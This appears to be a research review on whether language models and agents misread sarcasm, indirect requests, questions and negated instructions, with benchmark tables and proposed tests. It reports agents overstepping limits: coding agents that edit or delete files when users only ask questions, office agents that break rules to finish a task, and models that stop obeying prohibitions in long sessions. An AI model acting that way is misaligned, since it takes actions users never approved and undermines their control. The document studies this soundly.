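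In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) built a larger test partly from the same stories. Its 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, cover eight kinds of implied meaning. In each language, 25 questions are about sarcasm in short stories and 20 are about sarcasm in dialogue from a television comedy (*The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese). In one English exchange, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing him with oil, and the model has to work out that he finds the idea very unappealing.

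Two other parts of the test cover the related skills of understanding indirect speech and implied replies. In one question on indirect speech, a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" The implied replies are indirect answers to yes/no questions, such as "I'm more of a night owl" in reply to "Are you a morning person?"

Eight models each answered with a single number. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning and averaged the results over three wordings of the instructions. The table shows the English scores.

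| | Sarcasm in stories | Sarcasm on television | Indirect speech | Implied yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97% | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% | 93% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 50% | 80% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 48% | 95% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 35% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 47% | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 35% | 88% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 40% | 80% | 75% |
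| People | – | 85% | – | – |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Most models did much better on indirect speech than on sarcasm, though recognising a request in a story isn't the same as acting on one as an agent. Guessing would get half of the implied replies right, so the scores on them are less impressive than they look. Every wrong answer there confuses "yes" with "no", which means that Gemini inverted the meaning of 14% of the replies and the other models inverted 25% to 37%. Cao and colleagues didn't test people on these questions, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous replies.

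A wrong answer about sarcasm can be a literal reading, which inverts the speaker's meaning, or an irrelevant option. In the English stories, 94% of the wrong answers were literal. The last column below is the error rate multiplied by the literal share, which is how often a model took a remark at face value.

| | Wrong answers | Literal, among wrong answers | Literal, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
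| Models, English stories | 34% | 94% | 32% |
| Models, English television | 46% | 54% | 25% |
| People, English television | 15% | 45% | 6.5% |
| Models, Chinese television | 48% | 76% | 36% |
| People, Chinese television | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |

Across all answers, the models took sarcasm literally about four times as often as people did. The gap is smaller among errors on the English television items, where literal readings made up 54% of the models' errors and 45% of people's. The model figures are averages over eight models, half of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini took the remark literally in only 2 of its 75 answers about the English stories.

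Gemini also beat the human average on television sarcasm in both languages, but this comparison is weak. Each language had only 20 questions, and the researchers told the human participants, ten students, to go with their first interpretation. Scripts and discussions of a famous comedy are also likely to be in a model's training data. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept most of the dialogue word for word.

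Some models did much better in one language. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, interpreted 85% of the television sarcasm correctly in Chinese and 50% in English, while the American Llama-3.3-70B scored 35% in Chinese and 48% in English. The Chinese and English questions came from different programmes, so they may not have been equally hard. Across all the tasks, however, the American models averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, and the Chinese models did slightly better in Chinese.

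Cao and colleagues also tested four newer small models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters each, including Google's Gemma 4 E4B. These models correctly interpreted only 22% to 32% of the English television sarcasm, which is close to guessing.

### Sarcasm from other sources

A system that recognises one kind of sarcasm may miss another. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, Yi, Xia and Long (2025) trained three older language models to detect irony in six collections of posts from Twitter, Reddit and debate forums. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on new posts from the collection they had trained on, but often around 0.5 on posts from another platform.

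How well models recognise sarcasm also depends on the variety of English. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that, on the BESSTIE benchmark, models' skills carried over poorly from varieties such as British English to varieties such as Indian English, especially for sarcasm. This would make sense if recognising sarcasm depends on knowing what a speaker is likely to mean, since that knowledge is partly cultural.

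A typed command also lacks a tone of voice, so even a careful human reader might miss its sarcasm. In *MuSaG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) tested nine models on sarcasm from German television and found that people relied heavily on audio, whereas models did best with text.

### Asking the model to think first

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts that made the models write out reasoning before choosing an answer. One asked for general step-by-step thinking, and the other asked what the speaker was thinking, feeling or intending. Averaged over all the tasks and both languages, accuracy rose from 65% to 66% with the first prompt and to 67% with the second.

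In the English stories, literal answers made up 79% of the errors without either prompt. Step-by-step thinking raised that share to 80%, and the question about the speaker lowered it to 73%. The share moved in the same directions in Chinese and in the television dialogue. These figures pool sarcasm with other kinds of implied meaning, so the effect on sarcasm alone could be different.

In the English stories, the step-by-step prompt increased the share of errors that were literal answers, but it also slightly reduced the total number of errors, so literal answers stayed at roughly a fifth of all answers. The question about the speaker reduced them to roughly a sixth.

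Even that improvement may be partly an artefact of the test. The most effective version of the prompt asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning", which hints that the literal answer is wrong, as it always is in the sarcasm questions. A model that treated every remark as sarcastic would do very well, so the test can't show whether the prompt helps a model understand people or just makes it less likely to take any remark literally. Gemini, which rarely made literal errors without the prompt, did slightly worse with it.

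### Hearing sarcasm in sincere remarks

A test also needs sincere remarks to show whether a model mistakes them for sarcasm. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues rewrote their sarcastic stories so that the speaker meant the remark literally, a check similar to the matched pairs used to study negation. They then tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 25 sarcastic and 25 sincere stories.

When asked only what the speaker meant, Mistral gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48 in the sarcastic stories and 0.95 in the sincere ones. In a second method, Mistral first judged the speaker's strategy and then interpreted the remark accordingly. With the best version of this method, the probability of the correct meaning rose above 0.8 in the sarcastic stories but fell to 0.77 in the sincere ones. The method therefore reduced inversions of sarcastic remarks but increased inversions of sincere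 ones, although the average probability of the correct meaning across all the stories rose from 0.73 to 0.85.

The problem was Mistral's estimate of whether the speaker was being ironic or literal. The model gave irony an average probability of 0.88 when the speaker was being ironic, but gave literal speech only 0.55 when the speaker was sincere. It could usually recognise sarcasm if told to look for it, but it also often mistook sincere remarks for sarcasm.

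Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, found a similar trade-off in a larger model. They asked five models to label 690 lines of television dialogue as one of seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan or self-deprecating, or as not sarcastic. The models chose the right label only 34% to 57% of the time, but confusing two types of sarcasm doesn't reverse the meaning, whereas mistaking a sincere line for a sarcastic one does. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly labelled 9% of the sincere lines as sarcastic. When the prompt told it to look for a clash of emotions, it identified most types of sarcasm better but mislabelled 34% of the sincere lines. A human annotator mislabelled 5%.

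In one example, a character who suspects a friend of lying asks whether someone's walk went down "Liars' Lane" and then calls the friend a big liar. All the models classified this as sarcasm. The annotators judged it playful but not sarcastic, because the speaker really does think the friend is lying.

*Nek Minit* (2025), a study of sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, tested detection only on sarcastic text because it was mainly about explaining sarcasm. A model that called everything sarcastic would get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether models mistake sincere text for sarcasm.

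### Why an agent should ask instead of inverting

False alarms matter more when sarcasm is rare. Suppose that 2% of the commands an agent receives are sarcastic, and that the agent detects 95% of those but also flags 5% of the sincere ones. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the real share. The 5% matches the human annotator's rate in *Sarc7*.

Out of 1,000 commands, 20 are sarcastic and the agent flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sincere commands. That makes 68 flagged commands, of which only 19, or 28%, are sarcastic. In general, if a share *s* of commands is sarcastic, the agent detects a share *d* of those and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the proportion of flagged commands that are really sarcastic is

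*sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

An agent that did the opposite of every flagged command would therefore make things worse.

| What the agent does | Commands misread, per 1,000 | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every command literally | 20 | 0 |
| Does the opposite of every flagged command | 50 | 0 |
| Asks about every flagged command | 1 | 68 |

Under these assumptions, doing the opposite produces two and a half times as many inversions as ignoring sarcasm. It would be an improvement only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.9%, well under the human rate in *Sarc7*. Asking nearly eliminates the errors but requires a question for about one command in fifteen. An agent could ask only when the action would be hard to undo. The question should be phrased positively, such as "Do you want me to delete these files?", because the answer to a negative question can be ambiguous.

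This problem is hard to see in standard benchmarks because sarcasm is so common in them. In four of the six collections that Yi and colleagues used, half the examples are ironic. If the agent described above were run on those four, 95% of the examples it flagged would be ironic. In the collection with the least irony, where 14% of the examples are ironic, that figure would be 76%. The agent detects irony equally well in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the smaller share of ironic examples.

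### Sarcasm aimed at an assistant

No published study seems to have given agents sarcastic commands and checked what they did. Gao and colleagues warn that an AI could carry out a sarcastic command by mistake, but they tested only whether models could classify and write sarcasm. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes simulated users who become sardonic when they are impatient, but the program that writes their messages is instructed to keep the original intent, so the sarcasm changes the tone of a request without reversing its meaning.

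The closest evidence concerns sarcastic praise in voice conversations. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that listen and reply in speech, using sentences that a user might say in two ways. One is "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" The assistant should thank a user who sounds sincere, but if the user sounds sarcastic, it should apologise and ask what was wrong.

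An automatic judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for its content and tone of voice. On the sarcasm questions, OpenAI's gpt-4o-audio-preview averaged 2.96 and Google's Gemini 3.26. A system that transcribed the words and ignored the tone scored 3.01. The researchers explain that models often gave much the same reply to two versions of a question that differed in tone, earning a 5 on one and a 1 on the other, which averages to 3. So these models seem to have mostly ignored the speaker's tone. Further training raised the open model Kimi-Audio from 2.67 to 4.54, which shows that models can learn to use tone.

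The researchers chose sentences whose wording didn't give the sarcasm away, so the results don't show how often assistants miss sarcasm when the context makes it obvious. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Thanking a user for sarcastic praise is a mistake the user can easily correct, unlike deleting their files.

The tests of sarcasm in text don't show whether a model would obey a sarcastic command, because detecting sarcasm is a different task from responding to it. Asking "Is this sarcastic?" alerts the model to the possibility, and a multiple-choice question lists the correct interpretation among the options. A real command provides neither clue. In these tests, the model also judges what one character meant by a remark to another. When the remark is a command to the model itself, its training to follow instructions could make it more likely to take the words literally. A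 model could therefore pass every detection test and still obey a sarcastic command to delete the logs.

Researchers could easily test whether an agent takes sarcasm at face value. They could give it a folder of logs and the command "Oh sure, delete the old logs", followed by either "The auditors only want them on Monday", which makes the command sarcastic, or "The auditors finished with them on Monday", which makes it sincere. They could then check whether the agent deleted the files and count how often it asked first.

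## Do models miss requests made indirectly, or see requests that are not there?

Models do both. In tests of agents that use email and other tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra left more of the requested work undone when requests were worded indirectly, but it didn't clearly take more wrong actions. In another test, three coding agents changed files in 6% to 31% of sessions, although the user had only asked questions.

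These mistakes have different consequences. An agent that misses an indirect request usually just leaves the work undone, and the user can ask again. An agent that sees a request that isn't there may do something permanent, such as deleting a file when the user only asked "Why is this file here?" Missing an indirect *refusal* can lead an agent to do the opposite of what the user wanted. For example, an agent might ask "Shall I send it?" about an email, get the reply "I'd want legal to see it first," and send it anyway.

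### Rewording a request without changing it

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took requests from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite each in ten styles, including direct, indirect, formal and casual. The indirect version had to convey the request through a hint, a stated need, an observation or an expression of uncertainty. For example, "When does the meeting start?" might become "I can't tell from the email when the meeting starts." A separate program produced versions with the grammar of four varieties of English.

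A program then confirmed that each rewrite kept numbers and details such as addresses intact. GPT-5.4 judged whether it made exactly the same request as the original, whether it had the intended style and, for some styles, whether a real person might have typed it. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites by hand. They agreed with each other on every one about whether the meaning had changed, and on 80% about whether the text seemed human.

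The three benchmarks test different skills:

- EnronQA has 400 questions about emails from the archive of the company Enron. A search program finds five emails, and the model answers from them.
- ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent uses software tools. The agent succeeds only if it makes every required *tool call* (a command to one of the tools) and takes no incorrect action.
- WorkBench has 90 email tasks in a simulated office. The agent succeeds only if everything in the simulation ends up exactly as it should.

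The first row of the table shows how often GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded with the original wording, and the other rows show the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (*p* < 0.05).

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
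| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

On ToolTalk, the agent succeeded more than 40% less often when requests were worded indirectly. The direct rewrites had little effect, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop. Two other models also did much worse with indirect wording. GPT-5.4 mini fell 19.7 points from 37.3%, and the open model Kimi K2.6 fell 14.3 points from 39.3%.

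The dialect results are a worst case, because the program inserted as many dialect features as it could, and real speakers rarely use them all at once. Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons for GPT-5.6 Terra without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so about two asterisks could appear by chance even if wording made no difference. The results for indirect wording are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

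### Undone work, not wrong actions

When requests were worded indirectly, the share of required tool calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made on ToolTalk fell by 11.3 points. Its rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points, which could be due to chance. When requests were worded formally, the share of required calls it made fell by 10.3 points, and its rate of incorrect actions fell slightly. Doing the opposite of a request, such as cancelling a meeting it should have scheduled, would count as an incorrect action, so such reversals can't explain much of the drop in required calls. Most of the drop came from calls the model left out.

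WorkBench shows a similar pattern for formally worded requests. The share of tasks in which the agent made no tool calls rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, which roughly matches the drop in its score. Unwanted changes to the simulated office fell from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%.

When requests on WorkBench were worded indirectly, the agent nearly always made some tool calls, but they matched the required ones less well. Chen and colleagues conclude that it acted but got the wrong result. But unwanted changes didn't become more common here either, so many of the extra failures were probably tasks in which the agent looked something up and then didn't make the change the user wanted.

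Some of these omissions may be reasonable. An agent that responds to a hint by asking "Do you want me to delete it?" fails the test just like one that ignores the hint, although most users would much prefer the question.

Some of the rewrites may also have been unclear. For WorkBench, 26 of the 90 indirect rewrites failed the checks, often because hiding the action also hid which record the agent should change. The results still list all 90 tasks, and the loss of 10.7 points amounts to about ten of them, so the failed rewrites could account for the whole loss if the agent received them. On ToolTalk, 17% of the indirect messages failed the check for unchanged meaning, but the results cover 49 of the 50 conversations, and it isn't clear what wording the agent saw in place of the failed messages. Every indirect rewrite for EnronQA passed, so its 3.2-point loss, the smallest of the three, is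 the least likely to come from unclear rewrites.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do worse when a request is less explicit, which may partly explain why they do less when asked politely. The main verb in "Delete the old logs" names the action, but in "I wanted to check whether you could delete the old logs", the main verb is "wanted". On ToolTalk, the original main verb remained the main verb in 65% of direct rewrites, 27% of formal ones and 5% of indirect ones. On WorkBench, however, long, rambling rewrites displaced the main verb slightly more often than formal ones did, yet lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

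### Can models recognise an indirect request?

Models can fail to act on a hint even if they would interpret it correctly when asked. In the stories from Cao and colleagues, Gemini-3.5-Flash correctly interpreted 97% of indirect remarks. Other tests have found much lower scores, especially for older models and vaguer hints.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, put each test sentence in two situations. For example, "It's nice outside" is just an answer when a husband says it to his wife after she asks about the weather, but it is a suggestion to go out when a wife says it to a husband who has been lying on the sofa all day. The test has 120 such pairs, and for each situation the model chooses the speaker's purpose from four options. The researchers gave the questions to 52 people and to 12 models from 2023 and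 2024.

| | Literal uses | All indirect uses | Statements meant as requests or suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| Mistral Large | 84% | 56% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 31% | 26% |

Apart from Claude 3 Opus, the models did much better on literal uses than on indirect ones, by about 32 points on average. They did worst on statements meant to get someone to do something, the kind that matters most for an agent.

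Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one question, a restaurant employee tells waiting customers "It's sold out", and the official answer is that this suggests going elsewhere. All 52 people and all 12 models took it as information, so the official answer is probably wrong. By contrast, 51 of the people and 10 of the models recognised "It's too cold", said while pointing at an air conditioner, as a request.

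Newer models still have trouble with vague hints. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 45 English and 57 Korean questions. Each question combined a picture of a scene with a remark, and the model had to choose the speaker's purpose from four options.

| Type of request | Example | Average score, English | Average score, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
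| Conventional | "Can you open the window?" | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45% | 50% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 3, scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean, and GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%. Even these two averaged only 70% in English and 75% in Korean on mild hints. When models missed a hint, they mostly took the remark as a description of the scene, so an agent that made this mistake would probably do nothing.

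The pictures mattered less than the design suggests. When the researchers swapped them at random between questions, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English and 81% in Korean. In one question, the remark is "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?" and the correct answer is that the speaker wants to borrow the notes, which is clear without a picture. Every remark in the test is an indirect request, so a model that saw requests everywhere would not lose points for it.

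### Refusals that never say "no"

Tests of implied answers to yes/no questions are most similar to the exchange about the legal department. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used 600 such tests. In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work." For most models, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two endings, "which means no" and "which means yes". They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the answer directly.

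Models trained only to predict text, such as the original GPT-3, scored 51% to 61% without examples, where guessing gives 50%. ChatGPT scored 72%, GPT-4 scored 82%, and people averaged 86%. GPT-4 therefore reversed the meaning of 18% of the replies and people reversed 14%, though some of the human errors came from replies with more than one sensible reading or from mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4 reached the human level when it reasoned step by step.

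Newer models still misread some implied replies. Even Gemini-3.5-Flash got 14% of them wrong in the test from Cao and colleagues. In an example from *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages*, one person asks "do you have a dog in your house?" and the other replies "My wife is afraid of dogs." The 2023 model interpreted this as "yes", perhaps because it relied on the shared topic and did not infer what the wife's fear implies.

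Nobody seems to have published a test of indirect refusals given to an agent, and these rates don't carry over directly. An agent that mistakes an implied "no" for a "yes" acts against the user's wishes, for example by sending an email, whereas one that mistakes an implied "yes" for a "no" only delays the email. An agent can also ask again when a reply is unclear, but these tests force the model to choose.

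"I'd want legal to see it first" is also harder than "I have to work" because it sets a condition rather than giving a plain "no", and it may be an indirect request to send the draft to the legal department. An agent that forwards the draft might be helpful, or it might share something the user wasn't ready to share. The safest response is to hold the email and offer to forward the draft to legal.

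### Questions taken as commands

People sometimes see requests that aren't there too. Orsini and Brunato (2025) wrote 30 pairs of Italian scenes for *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*. Both scenes in a pair end with the same words. In one pair, Fausto asks Margherita "Can you drive?" In the first scene he is tired, so he probably wants her to drive. In the second she has a headache, so he is probably asking whether she feels up to it. People and models rated each interpretation from 1 (implausible) to 5 (very plausible). Each of the 21 people saw only one scene from any pair.

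| | Request scenes: "request" | Request scenes: "question" | Question scenes: "request" | Question scenes: "question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

People found the request just as plausible even in the scenes meant to be about real questions, and GPT-4o did the same. So a model that interprets "Can you drive?" as a request isn't necessarily making an error that a person would avoid. But an agent may act on that interpretation immediately.

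Lim and Neo (2026) measured how often models see requests that are not there in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had another model play the user and simulate the results of the agent's commands. This simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Each conversation continued for up to three exchanges, with the agent's reasoning turned on.

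Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. If every session had three questions and each was equally likely to prompt a change, the rates per question would be about 12%, 5% and 2%.

The count includes changes to comments and documentation, which don't affect how a program runs. A person who checked ten of the sessions without seeing the judge model's verdicts disagreed with it three times, each time about such changes. If the person's answers are weighted to represent the full set, about 55% of the flagged sessions would still count, or roughly 17, 8 and 3 per 100. Ten sessions are too few to correct the count precisely, and users still hadn't asked for the documentation changes.

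In one session, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another, the user asked Kimi K3 about a better way to handle part of the project. The model's reasoning included "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and it then edited a file. It inferred a request from a question, as an agent must also do to understand "Can you delete the old logs?"

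Treating a question as a request is sometimes defensible. In Kimi K3's worst-scoring session, the user asked why the agent had chosen one design and whether it wouldn't create a duplicate task. This sounds like a complaint, and some developers would want the agent to fix the problem. But the agent edited three files and added a change the user had never mentioned.

Most of these cases aren't inversions, because someone who asks for an explanation hasn't said whether anything should change. Deleting a file after "Why is this file here?" is an inversion only if the user wanted to keep it. The 6% to 31% range measures unrequested action, so adding it to the rates at which models miss a "not" would be a mistake.

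The problem occurs in real use as well as in simulations. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 10.2% of them, the agent had gone beyond the request. Two patterns were common: treating a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code, and expanding a narrow task. The first pattern therefore accounts for only part of the 10.2%. The records also leave out changes that developers accepted or undid without comment.

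According to *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, 18.2% of prompts ask the agent to help the user understand existing code or behaviour. If agents responded to these prompts with unrequested changes at the rates per question above, this would happen after roughly 0.4% to 2% of all prompts. This estimate is very rough, since the simulated questions may differ from the ones developers usually ask.

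Lim and Neo note that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, has reported that the model is too proactive when a user's intent is ambiguous. Moonshot suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. Agents may also depend heavily on users to state limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when the prompt no longer stated what it was allowed to do.

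An agent that acts more readily on hints will probably also act on more questions that aren't requests, so reducing one error may increase the other. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files least often in response to questions, but lost the most points on ToolTalk when requests were worded indirectly. The Kimi models showed the reverse pattern, but the comparison is weak because Kimi K2.6 was used in one test and Kimi K3 in the other, and Kimi K2.6 had fewer points to lose. A better test would give the same agent both indirect requests and plain questions, as Orsini and Brunato did with "Can you drive?", and check what it does.

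## What happens when an agent acts on the instruction?

Agents sometimes do what an instruction forbids, for reasons that vary with the kind of agent. In three experiments from 2026, robots seemed to miss the "not", one language model broke a formatting rule more often as its sessions got longer, and office agents often wrote a rule down correctly and then broke it to finish the job. Three well-publicised accidents with coding and email agents are harder to classify, mainly because much of the evidence about their causes comes from the agents themselves.

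### Telling a robot "not the knife"

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models on demonstrations paired only with affirmative instructions. They then tested the models in NegaBench, a simulation with ten scenes. Each model attempted 25 affirmative instructions and 13 negated ones, such as "Pick up the drink that is not red," 100 times each. An attempt at a negated instruction counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion.

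The last two columns show the results after the researchers applied NegaAlign, their training method for negation.

| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Affirmative, after NegaAlign | Negated, after NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 92.51% | 88.45% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 68.41% | 63.30% |
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 72.89% | 57.75% |

The affirmative instructions used the same scenes and objects, so π0.5 clearly had the skills that the negated instructions required. It failed to apply them when told what to avoid.

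Li and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a robot that hands over a knife when someone asks for a tool, "except the knife". They tested a similar request and four others on a real robot arm. The table shows how often π0.5 succeeded when asked directly for the allowed outcome, when asked directly for the excluded one, and when given the negated instruction.

| Negated instruction | Allowed outcome, asked directly | Excluded outcome, asked directly | Negated | Negated, after NegaAlign |
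|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife" | 96% | 76% | 34% | 74% |
| "Put the meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them" | 88% | 96% | 18% | 80% |
| "Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks" | 92% | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| "Clear the table and put everything into the cabinet except the diamond" | 88% | 92% | 2% | 100% |
| "Put a bowl into the microwave, except the stainless-steel bowl" | 96% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

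Each direct request had 25 trials and each negated one had 50. Overall, the success rate on negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%.

### How many of the failures were the forbidden act?

Li and colleagues recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. A robot can fail by doing the opposite of what it was asked, but also by dropping the right object or not picking anything up, so a 2.6% success rate doesn't mean a 97.4% inversion rate.

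Clumsiness explains few of the failures. On the real arm, π0.5 failed 8.4% of the affirmative trials. If clumsiness caused failures at that rate in the negated trials too, it would account for about 21 of the 219 failures there. That leaves about 198, or 79% of all the negated trials. Language also seems to be π0.5's main weakness in another test, which chained several tasks together. *APT* (2026) classified the model's 20 failures in that test and attributed all of them to misunderstanding the instruction.

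In one simulated scene, π0.5 was told to put either any food except the chips or any food except the fries on a plate. A hamburger was also available, so two of the three foods were always acceptable. If π0.5 had picked a food at random and moved it as reliably as usual, it would have succeeded about 63% of the time. It succeeded 5% of the time, which suggests that it tended to pick the food it was told to avoid.

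The knife is the weakest example, because π0.5's 34% success rate was not far below the roughly 48% that a robot would have achieved by picking randomly between a knife and a spoon. The microwave is much stronger evidence, because π0.5 never put the right bowl in, although it almost always did when asked for that bowl by name. Li and colleagues also published picture sequences of ten failures, and in all ten the robot did what the instruction had ruled out. They chose those examples, however, so the pictures can't establish a rate. Most of the failures were probably inversions, but nobody has counted how many were.

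The robot may simply be responding to the object the instruction names. "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife" mentions the knife but not the spoon, so it resembles the training instruction "Hand me the knife" more than "Hand me the spoon". Image generators that draw an elephant when told to leave it out may have a similar problem. To test this, researchers could ask for "a piece of tableware" with no exclusion and see how often the robot picks the knife.

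Robots can also fail because the instruction as a whole has too little effect on what they do. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained versions of robot-control models an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every episode. Five of the six often completed a task nobody had asked for. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that the models it tested mostly picked up the object they associated with the scene, even when the instruction named a different visible object.

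A robot like that would appear to invert a negated instruction whenever its habitual choice was the forbidden one. Habit can't explain most of the NegaBench results, because π0.5 reliably switched between the two bowls when the instruction named one of them. But a single wrong action by a robot is still poor evidence that it misread a "not".

### How NegaAlign changes the robot's choice

For each negated instruction, Li and colleagues wrote at least one plain instruction that satisfied it and one that it excluded. For the knife instruction, these were "Hand me the spoon" and "Hand me the knife". They then added small trainable layers to the part of the model that processes words and images, and left the rest unchanged.

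The new layers estimate whether the instruction contains a negation, which gives a number *g* between 0 and 1. They also calculate a change that would move the model's internal representation of the instruction towards the allowed version:

new representation = old representation + *g* × change

*g* should be close to 0 for "Hand me the knife", so the robot still hands over the knife. For "not the knife", *g* should be close to 1, which moves the representation towards "Hand me the spoon".

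Changing how the model represents the words isn't enough, because the words seem to guide the robot mainly by changing what it picks out in the picture. When the researchers blocked the movement-generating part of the model from reading the words directly, the robot's planned movements barely changed. When they instead stopped the words from affecting how the model processed the images, the model could no longer distinguish the allowed instruction from the excluded one. NegaAlign therefore also trains the model to process the picture under "not the knife" as it would under "Hand me the spoon". Without this second step, π0.5 succeeded on only 21% of the negated instructions.

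The method needs no new demonstrations. Training π0.5 on demonstrations of the negated tasks worked equally well, at 88.60%, but took about 180 hours instead of 4.6. Using a small language model to rewrite each negated instruction as a plain one worked less well, at 55.70%. The small model sometimes dropped the exclusion, turning "any food except the chips" into "any food".

The main weakness is that Li and colleagues trained and tested NegaAlign on the same negated instructions. The model may have learned to match thirteen sentences to thirteen actions without learning what "not" means. A better test would use new exclusions, such as "not the fork", in scenes with more than one acceptable object. Even after training, the real robot failed the knife task in 13 of 50 trials, which would be far too often for use in a kitchen.

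### Prohibitions in long sessions

A language model may follow a prohibition at first and break it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured this in simulated sessions where models helped investigate a fault in a web application. Early in each session, the model read a document with eight rules and acknowledged them.

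Three of the rules required each reply to start with "STATUS:", end with an audit tag, and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns of conversation, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

Gamage tested 12 models in March and April 2026 but has rule-by-rule results for only four of them. The decline is clearest in Mistral Large 3, an open model from the French company Mistral. The table shows how often it followed four of the rules, with 30 sessions at each length.

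| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | No headings | Include the incident number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 87% | 100% |

Gamage's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, but this figure (the first column) covers only one formatting rule in one model. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance still fell, from about 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16 and 71% at turn 25. Compliance with the three requirements stayed at 93% or higher throughout.

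"Prohibitions decay and requirements hold" is a fair description of Mistral, but the other models don't fit the pattern as well. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke none of the eight rules in 178 sessions. In another 185 sessions with descriptions of 20 extra tools in its context, it used bullet points twice. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 increasingly used bullet points, but it also left the required audit tag out of more than half of its summaries at every length. Nvidia's Nemotron did badly on all three requirements at turn 5 and mostly improved later.

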